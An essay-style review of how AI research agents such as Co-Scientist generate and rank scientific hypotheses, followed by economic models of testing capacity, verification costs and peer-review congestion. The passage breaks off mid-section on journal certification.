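# Human Oversight of AI-Generated Scientific Hypotheses: Can Validation and Review Keep Pace?

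## How AI systems generate hypotheses and how science checks them

A hypothesis is a proposed answer to a scientific question, and it must be possible for a test to show that the answer is wrong. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, code and reasoning in reply to a prompt. They can now read much of a field's literature and propose hypotheses within days. Some LLMs drive AI research agents, which plan and carry out several research steps, such as searching papers, running code and writing up results. Finding out which hypotheses are true still takes experiments and expert readers.

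Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) treats this as a change in the economics of science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances through conjectures and refutations. According to the essay, AI agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap, while refutations are still slow and costly because they depend on laboratories and institutions. Google DeepMind builds such agents, and the essay draws on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, so it offers a thesis rather than a measurement. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) had already made a similar argument, that a flood of plausible, untested hypotheses could slow science down, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS devoted a 2026 workshop, *AI for Science*, to the problem.

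Researchers disagree about whether ideas were ever scarce. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Ryan Cory-Wright, one of Cornelio's co-authors, says the bottleneck has shifted from producing ideas to filtering them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that most scientists never ran short of ideas and that many already struggle to get time in experimental facilities. A survey of 637 US and UK researchers, which Gamble (2026) describes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, also points to backlogs of untested hypotheses. If testing was always the limit, AI has only lengthened the queue, and a better idea generator helps mainly by raising the base rate, the share of untested hypotheses that are true.

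Judging the thesis therefore means asking whether AI-generated hypotheses are any good, whether people can tell, and whether the world has enough verification capacity. Verification capacity is the amount of checking that the available people, laboratories and tools can do in a given time.

### From literature-based discovery to language models

Automated hypothesis generation is older than LLMs. In *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation*, Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) trace one line of it to 1980s programs that used hand-written rules of thumb to rediscover known physical laws. Another line began in 1986, when Don Swanson of the University of Chicago's library school compared two unrelated sets of medical papers, one on fish oil and the other on Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers spasm in the cold. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery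 workflow* recounts, Swanson noticed that Raynaud patients tended to have viscous blood and platelets that clump readily, and that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both problems. He proposed that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had suggested in print.

The method became known as literature-based discovery, and its logic as the ABC model. If one literature links A to B, another links B to C, and no publication links A to C, that missing link is a candidate hypothesis. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) distinguishes open discovery, which starts from A alone and searches for promising Bs and Cs, from closed discovery, which starts from a suspected link between A and C and looks for the B that would explain it.

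Swanson's hypothesis was also tested. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had run a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 Raynaud patients and concluded that it may improve their tolerance of cold. The trial was small and offered modest support. Swanson had formed the hypothesis alone from article titles, but testing it required a clinic and volunteers, and the first report came about two years after the hypothesis.

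Later work automated the reading. Researchers built knowledge graphs, which represent concepts as points and relations such as "treats" as lines between them, and trained algorithms to predict missing lines. They then trained neural networks to score whole A–B–C paths. Both approaches could only propose a link between two named concepts. LLMs removed that restriction. SciMON, one of the systems Kastrin and colleagues survey, writes an idea in full sentences and revises it until it differs enough from published work. Kastrin and colleagues identify validation as an unsolved problem for the LLM systems, as expert checking had been for the older ones.

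### Inside a system that generates, criticises and ranks

Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini models, is the best-documented example of the current design. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a supervisor program that hands out work to specialised agents. Each agent is a Gemini model with its own instructions and tools. A run goes roughly like this:

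1. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, such as the techniques the laboratory can use. The system turns this into a plan that includes the criteria for scoring hypotheses later, for example novelty and feasibility.
2. A Generation agent searches the web for relevant papers, summarises them and proposes hypotheses. It may simulate a debate among experts, or look for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they held.
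3. A Reflection agent plays the peer reviewer. A quick pass discards obvious failures. The survivors get a full review with a literature search, and a deeper review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately.
4. A Ranking agent runs a tournament. It sets two hypotheses against each other, argues the merits of both and picks a winner. A Proximity agent maps which hypotheses resemble each other, so that similar ones meet more often.
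5. An Evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the leaders. Its versions enter the tournament as new contestants and do not replace the originals, so a bad revision cannot push out a good idea.
6. A Meta-review agent collects the criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. At the end it writes an overview for the scientist, who also receives the ranked list.

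The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points for a win and loses them for a defeat. In standard Elo, a contestant with rating A has an expected score against one with rating B of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a lead of 200 points predicts victory in about 76% of matches. According to *EvoScientist* (2026), which describes a similar system, the reason for using Elo is that pairwise comparisons can produce a stable order from noisy judgements without anyone having to calibrate an absolute scale of quality.

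The rating is not checked against anything outside the tournament, so even a pool made up entirely of false hypotheses has a winner. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes debates, tournaments and reviewer agents as one model grading another, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that their Elo scores are not based on independent ground truth. One of their tests suggests that machine criticism is more useful when the agent can look things up. When the Reflection agent rated the novelty of ideas that were already in print, its average score was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

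Co-Scientist's literature search relies on open-access papers and covers few negative results, meaning studies that did not find an expected effect or relationship. An idea that several laboratories have tried and dropped without publishing can therefore look new.

### The four checks

Verification covers all work that establishes whether a research output can be relied on. Cornelio and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for validating a hypothesis against theory or data, but findings normally undergo other checks too. Validation tests the hypothesis itself, by experiment, new data or proof. In peer review, other experts assess a manuscript or grant application before a journal accepts it or a funder pays for it. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it. Reproduction means rerunning a study's analysis on its own data and code to see whether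 the results are the same. Replication means repeating the study with new data to see whether the finding holds.

| Check | Who does it | What it uses up | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The research team or a partner laboratory | Anything from seconds of computing to a full clinical trial | A hypothesis that fails under the conditions of the test | Failure under other conditions; a lucky result |
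| Peer review | Other experts in the field, usually unpaid | Expert reading time, and weeks or months of waiting | Weak reasoning, missing controls, ignored prior work | Errors in data or code that reviewers never open; invented data |
| Reproduction | Anyone with the data, the code and the skill | Analyst time and computing, but no new experiment | Coding mistakes and misreported numbers | Bad measurements; a flawed design |
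| Replication | Preferably a separate team | Often about as much as the original study | Chance findings and quirks of one laboratory | A flaw that both studies share |

Less demanding checks miss many errors that more demanding ones later find. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams, who announced in 1924 that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift predicted by general relativity. Both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were faulty, and it took decades for later experiments to correct the result. They also cite reports of new catalysts that other chemists could not reproduce because the original chemists had miscalculated the proportions of their reagents. Other researchers had cited those papers widely before they were retracted.

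Peer reviewers have also lost an easy way to tell strong applications from weak ones. Google DeepMind, citing the research-policy scholars James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees, notes that good writing no longer separates the two, since an AI agent can produce it for anyone.

### Where people come in

Human oversight of such a system involves several jobs that take very different amounts of time. Choosing the question is quick. Gottweis and colleagues report that an expert clinician took less than an hour to write the research goal for a study that used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

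Choosing what to test took roughly three hours. This step is called prioritisation, which means ranking candidate hypotheses or papers to decide which get scarce tests or reviewers. In one round of the leukaemia work, oncologists received the system's 30 highest-ranked drugs and picked five for the laboratory, some of which inhibited the cancer cells. The experiment could not show how many of the other 25 would have done the same. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so discarding one may mean missing a discovery, but every invalid candidate that gets through takes up expert time.

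In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether AI agents could also make this choice. They took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, hid what each laboratory did next, and asked the agents to commit to a next step. Biologists verified the tasks, each of which was scored on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but often failed to pick the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The benchmark comes from Gamow Labs, a company that works in this area, and it treats each laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, which it may not always have been. Still, the results suggest that the agents are weak at choosing experiments, which determines how laboratories use scarce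 bench time.

The time needed to judge a result is harder to estimate. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for keeping proposal, execution and physical validation separate, because a successful software run does not confirm a scientific result. Even when the output is a mathematical argument, a person may have to fill gaps and correct errors. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a complexity theorist wrote up a theorem with Gemini 3 Pro over eight prompts. The model drafted the paper and expanded the proofs, while the theorist pointed out missing prior work and corrected a false assumption in a lemma. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes a procedure for such corrections, in which the AI system lists every assumption it has added to the researcher's input, the researcher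 approves or rejects each one, and software checks that the conclusions follow. This saves a great deal of reading, provided the researcher can recognise a bad assumption on the list.

Someone must also answer for the result. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* points out that peer review developed around human contributors whom others could question and sanction, and that an AI agent is not such a contributor. This issue arose in practice in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. A Japanese-language article, MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, reported objections to treating an AI system as the discoverer, on the grounds that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. Whoever gets the credit, the scientists who publish such a finding must defend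 it, including reasoning they may not have read in full.

### Why some checks cost so much more than others

Two things largely set the price of validation: whether agreed rules settle the answer, and how fast the thing under test moves.

Mathematical proofs are the easiest to check. Once a proof is written in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks every step, can accept or reject it without an expert reader. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, attribute recent progress on decades-old open problems to this nearly effortless checking, both in mathematics and in the search for better programs. A system can generate huge numbers of candidates when each failure takes almost no time or resources.

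A computer can score a candidate algorithm or formula quickly, but the score is useful only insofar as it reflects the real world. Google DeepMind makes this point about AlphaEvolve, its own search agent. A catalyst that scores well in code is only a lead until a chemist makes it and measures it. Formulas are also hard to check because many different equations can fit the same data. Cornelio and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, which gives each candidate equation two error scores, one for its distance from the data and one for its distance from what a theorem prover can derive from background theory. An equation that fits the data but contradicts known physics then ranks lower. The method needs the theory in the form of axioms, but the natural sciences have no agreed set, and quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not even consistent with each other. In much of biology, theory is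 less formal and depends more on context, so researchers have to rely more on experiments.

The speed of a cell assay is limited by how fast the cells grow. For the leukaemia drug combinations, Gottweis and colleagues exposed cells to the drugs for 72 to 96 hours and ran each experiment three times. More robots would allow more dishes at once, but they would not shorten the time each dish needs. The results are also incomplete, because cells in a dish cannot show whether a drug reaches its target in the body, what else it does there, or how patients differ. Gottweis and colleagues say that strong results in cells do not guarantee success in people.

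A clinical trial can answer some of those questions, but it is much harder to run. Patients vary, so a treatment's effect shows up only as a statistical difference between groups. Ethics limits what researchers may try and on whom. The trial also has to last long enough for the outcome to occur. Randomised controlled trials remain the standard, but Cornelio and colleagues note that practical constraints often lead medical researchers to use observational studies and pooled analyses of existing data. AI can generate hypotheses quickly, but those that compete for the same patients cannot all be tested in trials.

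## Economic models of discovery when ideas are cheap and tests are costly

A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test has to decide which to test first and when to give up. The economist Martin Weitzman modeled this kind of choice in 1979. In his model, a searcher faces a row of closed boxes, pays to open each one, and stops when the next box is not worth the cost of opening it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) replaced the boxes with hypotheses and added a predictive model that estimates which ones are worth testing.

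### Searching from the top of a ranking

Their running example is the search for a drug molecule that binds to a particular protein. If a molecule can include or leave out each of N components, there are 2^N candidates, so 30 components give more than a billion. A predictive model, which may be a theory, a chemist's intuition or an AI system, assigns each candidate a probability of success. The chemist ranks the candidates and tests them from the top, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, falls below the cost of a test.

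Agrawal and colleagues treat the ranked list as a hazard function, a tool from survival statistics. In medicine, a hazard is a patient's chance of dying in a given period after surviving all the earlier ones. Here it is the chance that the candidate at a given rank succeeds after every candidate above it has failed. If those chances are q1, q2, q3, …, the probability that z tests all fail is S(z) = (1 − q1)(1 − q2)…(1 − qz), and the probability of a discovery is 1 − S(z). The average number of tests is 1 + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(z − 1), since each test happens only if all the previous ones failed.

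The table applies these formulas to three invented rankings. A test costs 5% of what a success is worth, so the chemist stops when the chance of success drops below 5%.

| Source of the ranking | Chance of success, from the top | Most tests worth running | Average tests run | Chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% | 3 | 2.7 | 22% |
| AI that mainly rules candidates out | 30%, 20%, 4%, 2% | 2 | 1.7 | 44% |
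| AI that also finds more good leads | 30%, 20%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% | 5 | 3.2 | 56% |

Better prediction shortens a search by putting likely successes first in the order of testing. For a fixed maximum number of tests, Agrawal and colleagues prove that a ranking with better cumulative odds at every rank makes discovery more likely and the average search shorter. But a chemist with a better ranking will also reconsider when to stop. Demand for tests then falls if the AI mostly exposes bad candidates, but it can rise if the AI makes more candidates worth trying. A laboratory may also take on problems it would have left alone if searches were longer.

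Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the effects of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They found that the rate of experiments to determine those shapes had hardly changed, and that researchers seemed to use the predictions to help with these experiments rather than replace them. Basic research shifted toward proteins that previously had no known structure, growing by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Early drug development has shown no similar shift so far.

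### A laboratory with 20 tests a year

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory can run 20 tests a year and that 10% of its ideas are true. If its tests are always right, it finds about 2 true ideas a year. An AI system that adds 10,000 ideas of the same quality doesn't raise that number, because the laboratory can still test only 20. If the system instead ranks the ideas so well that 30% of the top 20 are true, the laboratory finds 6. If the laboratory could also run twice as many tests, and 30% of the ideas it tested were still true, it would find 12.

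Ranking and testing therefore make each other more valuable. Twenty extra tests bring 2 more discoveries without the ranking and 6 more with it. The total of 12 with ranking is generous, since ideas ranked 21st to 40th should be less promising than the top 20. If 15% of those lower-ranked ideas were true, the total would be 9. A laboratory that adds no tests still benefits from the better ranking, but it misses the discoveries that extra tests would bring.

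Slow tests can also reduce the number of candidates worth testing. A laboratory may have to run many slow tests at once, and it then pays for all of them even if one would have been enough. In the last row of the table, five candidates are worth testing one after another, but only three are worth testing together. The fourth has an 8% chance of success, but it is needed only if the first three fail, which happens about half the time. Including it therefore raises the chance of at least one success by about 4 percentage points, which is worth less than the test costs.

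Agrawal and colleagues (2023) conclude that laboratories tend to run either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. Fast sequences can be more profitable, and each result can improve the next prediction. But switching to them takes investment and reorganisation, so a whole field can stay with slow parallel testing even when switching would be profitable. The researchers therefore see a case for public support of "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system picks an experiment, a robot runs it and the result updates the AI. They also note that failed experiments often stay in laboratory notebooks, which leaves predictive models without data they need.

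### What a positive result is worth

So far we have assumed that every positive test result is correct. Agrawal and colleagues assume this too, and in a footnote they sketch a correction that gives every positive result the same chance of being wrong. In practice, that chance depends heavily on the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

Take a test with 80% power, meaning that it detects 80% of true hypotheses, and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of false hypotheses pass it. The share of positive results that are true is

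(power × base rate) / (power × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

For 1,000 tests, this gives:

| Base rate | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The test is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 1%, false hypotheses are so common that the small share that pass the test outnumber the true ones. Even if the laboratory worked as carefully as before, an AI system that fills the queue with plausible but mostly false ideas would make positive results less trustworthy, while one that ranks hypotheses well would make them more trustworthy.

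Replication raises the share of positive results that are true, and it adds few tests because only the positives need repeating. At a base rate of 1%, repeating the 58 or so positive tests would leave about 6 true hypotheses and 2 or 3 false ones, so roughly 72% of the survivors would be true. This assumes that the second test does not repeat the errors of the first. Most of the time would go to the initial 1,000 tests, which would take the laboratory in the example 50 years.

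### Weak links

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for posing questions, forming ideas, designing candidates and testing them. How much AI helps at each stage varies by field. Machine learning researchers can run thousands of experiments a day because each test only requires running code, but tests of new materials are slower and more expensive. The chapter describes how scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide from air. Critics questioned how well the proposed materials would bind the gas, and one of the scientists replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. The chapter also cites Cavalli (2024), who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists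 after AlphaFold arrived, to validate and interpret its predictions.

The formula does not contain the bottleneck that these examples suggest. It multiplies four terms, so making one of them ten times larger makes the result ten times larger, even if testing never improves. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the team always has enough scientists to run the tests it needs.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula that does have a bottleneck. Their subject is the whole economy, in which producing goods or ideas takes many tasks, and a large amount of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. They call such tasks weak links. In symbols, output is

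Y = (Σ Yi^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where Yi is the amount of task i and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. They set σ below 1. To apply this to research, suppose there are only two tasks, producing ideas and testing them, and that σ is 0.5. The formula then becomes 1 / (1/ideas + 1/tests). With one unit of each, output is 0.5. Ten times as many ideas raise it to 0.91, and infinitely many raise it only to 1. After that, only more testing can help.

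Much of the disagreement about AI and discovery thus comes down to how well the stages of research can substitute for each other. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the wider dispute over AI and economic growth to the same source. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in the model around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and describe one of their measurements as heroic, because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each year.

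Their historical results also show how automation relieves weak links. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Most of the gain came from handing more tasks to machines that were improving quickly. For science, this suggests that automating tests may eventually matter more than improving idea generation. Choosing the tests may be a weak link too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that however fast computers become, people must still decide "what hypothesis to test".

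### The cost of checking and the supply of checkers

In these models, the cost of a test is either given or falls as people invest in speed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, worry that checking will become harder to afford because the people who can do it will become scarcer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at practically every task. The paper's argument covers all skilled work and starts from two costs.

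The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by computing power times available knowledge. Both computing power and knowledge are growing, so this cost keeps falling. The cost to verify the result is

expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time before it becomes clear whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for a programming error and years for a business investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even when the expert is not checking, because someone remains responsible for any error not yet found. Experienced experts spot problems sooner but also earn more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, hiring them makes verification more expensive.

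Catalini and colleagues then compare the share of tasks that machines can do more cheaply than people with the share that people can afford to verify. They call the difference the measurability gap. If machines can do seven out of ten tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check five, the gap is two tenths. The amount of unchecked work could be larger, though, because some of the five checkable tasks may not be among the seven. If only four are, three automated tasks go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for such tasks anyway, because the firm gets the benefit and others bear much of the risk.

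They expect the gap to widen partly because of what they call the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, people become experts through education and practice, and their expertise fades if they do not renew it. Much of the practice comes from routine work, which AI takes over first. The model multiplies education by practice, so no amount of education produces new experts without some practice. If expertise faded by 5% a year, an illustrative rate, half of it would be gone in about 14 years. Senior experts speed up the process when they correct AI systems, because their corrections become training data.

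In a laboratory, students who never run routine assays or clean messy data might not learn to recognise a result that is too good to be true. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from outside science. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where AI supported people's judgement. This suggests that the effect depends on how employers use the technology. Catalini and colleagues propose replacing the lost practice with realistic simulations, which AI could make cheap and tailor to each trainee.

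### Can AI make checking cheap too?

Verification stays scarce and costly in this account partly because of how Catalini and colleagues define it. They count only checks that nobody has yet turned into a reliable measurement. Once a check becomes routine, like a unit test in software, they reclassify it as ordinary work that a machine can do. A proof assistant's check of a mathematical proof would fall into the same category. If these routine checks count too, verification is already cheap in parts of mathematics and computing, and robots could lower its cost in some laboratories, though they cannot make cells or patients respond faster.

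AI could also reduce the work of choosing which ideas to test. The 2026 chapter by Agrawal and colleagues gives human judgement an essential role for roughly the next ten years, but this is a working assumption, not a finding. An AI reviewer would not have to be very accurate to be useful. If it kept 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones, then from 1,000 ideas of which 100 were true, it would pass on 80 true ideas and 180 false ones. Without using any bench time, this would raise the base rate from 10% to 31%, about the improvement that tripled the discoveries in the laboratory example.

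A second AI reviewer of the same quality would raise the base rate to 64% if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would approve the same 260 ideas and the base rate would stay at 31%, but each idea would have two approvals. Catalini and colleagues warn about this false confidence, since AI systems trained in similar ways are likely to share blind spots. To find out how much the mistakes overlap, a laboratory would have to test some of the ideas itself, including a few that both reviewers rejected, and those tests would use up some of its 20 a year.

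## Economic models of peer review when papers are cheap to produce

In the laboratory examples, hypotheses simply arrive in a queue, whereas authors decide what to submit to journals with the reviewers in mind. Peer review therefore filters research twice, first when authors hold back papers they expect a journal to reject and again when reviewers judge the rest. Recent models describe how papers that are easy to produce could weaken this process by overloading reviewers, removing a clue that editors use to direct scrutiny, or making acceptance mean less.

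### Congestion

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models an elite journal with room for a fixed share of a field's papers. Every author has one finished manuscript and a rough private sense of how good it is. Submitting has a cost c, which includes the delay in publishing elsewhere, and acceptance is worth v. Reviewers give each paper a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, and the journal accepts the highest-scoring papers until it is full. An author gains from submitting when the chance of acceptance times v exceeds c, so the least confident author who still submits has a c/v chance of acceptance. Because only this ratio matters, halving c has the same effect as doubling v.

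Less accurate reviewing attracts more submissions, because a paper that would almost certainly fail a careful review has some chance with a careless one. The economists Adda and Ottaviani showed this in a model of grant competitions. Bergstrom and Gross, who adapt that model, add that more submissions also make reviewing less accurate, because editors must ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less expert ones. The increase in errors then attracts still more submissions.

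The table shows the model's results for values that Bergstrom and Gross use as illustrations. The journal can publish 20% of all manuscripts. At first, the typical error in both reviewers' scores and authors' views of their own work is as large as the typical spread in quality between papers. The doubling of reviewers' errors in the last row is an assumption, not an estimate.

| Situation | Lowest chance worth taking (c/v) | Authors who submit | Submissions accepted |
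|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 55% | 37% |
| Submitting costs half as much | 10% | 74% | 27% |
| Submitting costs half as much and reviewers' errors double | 10% | 90% | 22% |

Reviewers' work in this example grows by almost two thirds only because authors hold back fewer of the papers they have already written. Any additional AI-written manuscripts would increase it further. In *Tenure Under Pressure*, Jiang (2025) simulated a surge of such manuscripts at business journals and found that acceptance rates fell sharply, which follows almost directly from assuming that the journals cannot publish more.

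Less accurate reviewing hurts authors and reviewers, but it may not hurt readers, because although the journal chooses less well, it also receives good papers that overly modest authors would have kept back. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes an older simulation with similarly mixed results, in which more submissions improved a journal up to a saturation point and made it worse after that.

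Having several elite journals adds to reviewers' load because authors can send a rejected paper to the next one. Bergstrom and Gross illustrate this with an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try any number of journals. Only the best papers are submitted, and all of them are eventually published. Reviewers therefore sort nothing, and their repeated rejections only deter authors with weaker papers from submitting. A journal can protect its reviewers by having editors reject more papers before review (desk rejection), but journals that share reviewers have too little incentive to do this because part of the reviewer time each one saves benefits the others. Bergstrom and Gross prove several of their main claims for a single journal, but their results for several journals and for desk rejection rest partly on numerical examples.

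The weakest assumption in these models is that busier reviewers make larger errors. In the model from *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026), doubling the errors lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%, even without the feedback through authors' decisions. Tang and colleagues estimated reviewers' errors at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025, and they see the results as support for the assumption. But they also cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two independent committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, with five times as many submissions, the rate of disagreement was the same.

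A growing conference may also gain potential reviewers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes drawing reviewers from the people who submit papers, so that reviewing capacity grows with the number of submissions. Peers would first sort short summaries, and fewer papers would get full reviews. In the proposal's simulations, this system accepts 90% of papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, even if every judgement is twice as noisy as today's. However, the simulations include no low-effort submissions, and people who mass-produce papers might not make good reviewers.

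### Loss of a signal

Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, shows how cheap production could do damage even if the number of researchers submitting papers stayed the same. The model concerns the scope of a paper, meaning a visible feature that takes work to produce and makes the paper potentially more valuable. The number of experiments is one example. Scope can help an editor find strong papers as long as weaker researchers find it too expensive to match. The model works like this:

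1. Researchers know how promising their own projects are, but the editor does not.
2. The editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope.
3. Each researcher chooses a scope. The researcher's payoff is the paper's verified value, which is the scientific contribution that review can be expected to establish, minus the cost of producing the paper.
4. Reviewers examine the papers. Broader papers and deeper reviews take more time.
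5. Reviewers decide how many hours to offer by weighing the cost of their time against the average verified value that an hour produces.

The editor chooses the rule in step 2 to get the most verified value from the available hours. Achim therefore asks how well peer review could work at best, without assuming that editors are careless.

In the simplest version, a researcher has a sound idea with probability π, which rises with the researcher's quality and the paper's scope. Reviewers who examine the paper to depth r confirm a sound idea with probability 1 − e^(−λr), where λ measures how quickly evidence turns up. The verified value is

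π × (1 − e^(−λr)).

If λ is 1, reviewing to a depth of 1 confirms 63% of sound ideas, and reviewing to a depth of 2 confirms 86%. The planned reviewing time is scope times depth, so a paper with twice as many experiments takes twice as long to review to the same depth.

Lower production costs make it easier for weak researchers to imitate strong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper with four extra experiments gets a deeper review, which is worth 3 units to a weak researcher. If each experiment costs 1 unit, imitating a strong researcher costs 4 and isn't worthwhile. If AI halves the cost of an experiment, imitation costs 2 and the weak researcher will do it. The editor can remove the gain from imitation by asking for six extra experiments, but reviewers then have to check all six. If each experiment costs 0.1 units, the editor would have to ask for 30. Achim proves that, in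 general, as production costs approach zero, keeping a fixed reward for strong papers eventually takes more reviewing time than any finite supply can provide.

The editor can instead reduce the reward for imitating strong papers by reviewing those papers less deeply and weak papers more deeply. Both changes move reviewers' time away from where it would establish the most knowledge. Eventually the editor may give up and treat strong and weak researchers alike.

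Once production is cheap enough that every researcher finds it worthwhile to take part, making it cheaper still cannot increase the knowledge that a given number of reviewing hours establishes, and may reduce it. Achim shows this by comparing two such levels of technology. If production cost slightly more, the editor's best rule at the cheaper level would still work and would use the same hours, because weak researchers would have even less reason to imitate strong ones. An editor facing higher production costs can therefore do at least as well.

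Reviewers then see that their hours achieve less and offer fewer of them. How much this adds to the loss depends on how useful extra hours are. If 10% more reviewing time would yield about 5% more verified knowledge, and the burden of each additional hour rises steadily, reviewers' working fewer hours turns a 3% loss into a 4% loss.

The main theorem rules out a lasting rise in verified knowledge but does not by itself prove a continuing fall. Verified knowledge levels off if the editor eventually treats everyone alike. It keeps falling if, roughly, broad scope saves more reviewing time for strong researchers than for weak ones, so that treating everyone alike is never the editor's best choice.

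The result reverses if the editor can see the quality of each project. Weak researchers then gain nothing from imitation, and more researchers find it worthwhile to take part as papers become easier to produce. Verified knowledge and reviewing time either rise or stay level. The damage in this model comes from lost information, so an early check that reliably revealed quality would help, as would tools that let reviewers work faster. A fee that rises with scope could also replace the lost deterrent.

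Society may be better off even when verified knowledge falls. Suppose verified knowledge falls from 10 units to 9 while the cost of producing papers falls from 4 to 1. If reviewers' costs stay the same, the net benefit rises by 2 units. Achim concludes that total welfare can rise or fall. The model formalizes the argument by Catalini and colleagues that verification becomes the limiting step, but it does not show that cheap research is bad overall.

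Two of the model's assumptions are especially doubtful. The first is that AI makes papers cheaper to produce but leaves the cost of a reviewer's hour unchanged, which would be wrong if AI also took over much of the checking. The second is that researchers always prefer a deeper review because they value what it can establish. An author who mainly wants another publication might prefer a shallow review, and in that case the promise of close scrutiny would deter weak papers instead of attracting them.

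The evidence that signals are weakening is indirect. A study by Kusumegi and co-authors, cited by Achim, found that more sophisticated writing is associated with lower publication success among manuscripts written with LLMs and higher success among other manuscripts. Galdin and Silbert found that generative AI made tailored job applications less informative to employers. Neither result concerns scope, which is harder to fake than prose when the experiments are real.

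### Dilution of the certificate

Acceptance by a journal also certifies to readers that experts found a paper worthwhile, which helps the author's career. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, ask when this certification encourages good research. They compare a journal with a platform that uses AI to check papers for technical errors but has no human experts to judge the papers' significance.

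Authors divide their effort between substance, which is the work that determines what a paper establishes, and presentation. Each has a reward slope, the career benefit from one more unit of it. Call the slope for substance A and the slope for presentation B. If χ and κ measure the cost of substance and of presentation, ρ measures how much the two compete for an author's time, and θ is the author's ability, the best amount of substance is

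θ(κA − ρB) / (χκ − ρ²).

A higher reward for substance increases substantive work, and a higher reward for presentation crowds it out. A journal raises both rewards if its reviewers respond to both qualities. It therefore produces more substantive work than the platform only if

reviewers' weight on presentation / reviewers' weight on substance < κ/ρ.

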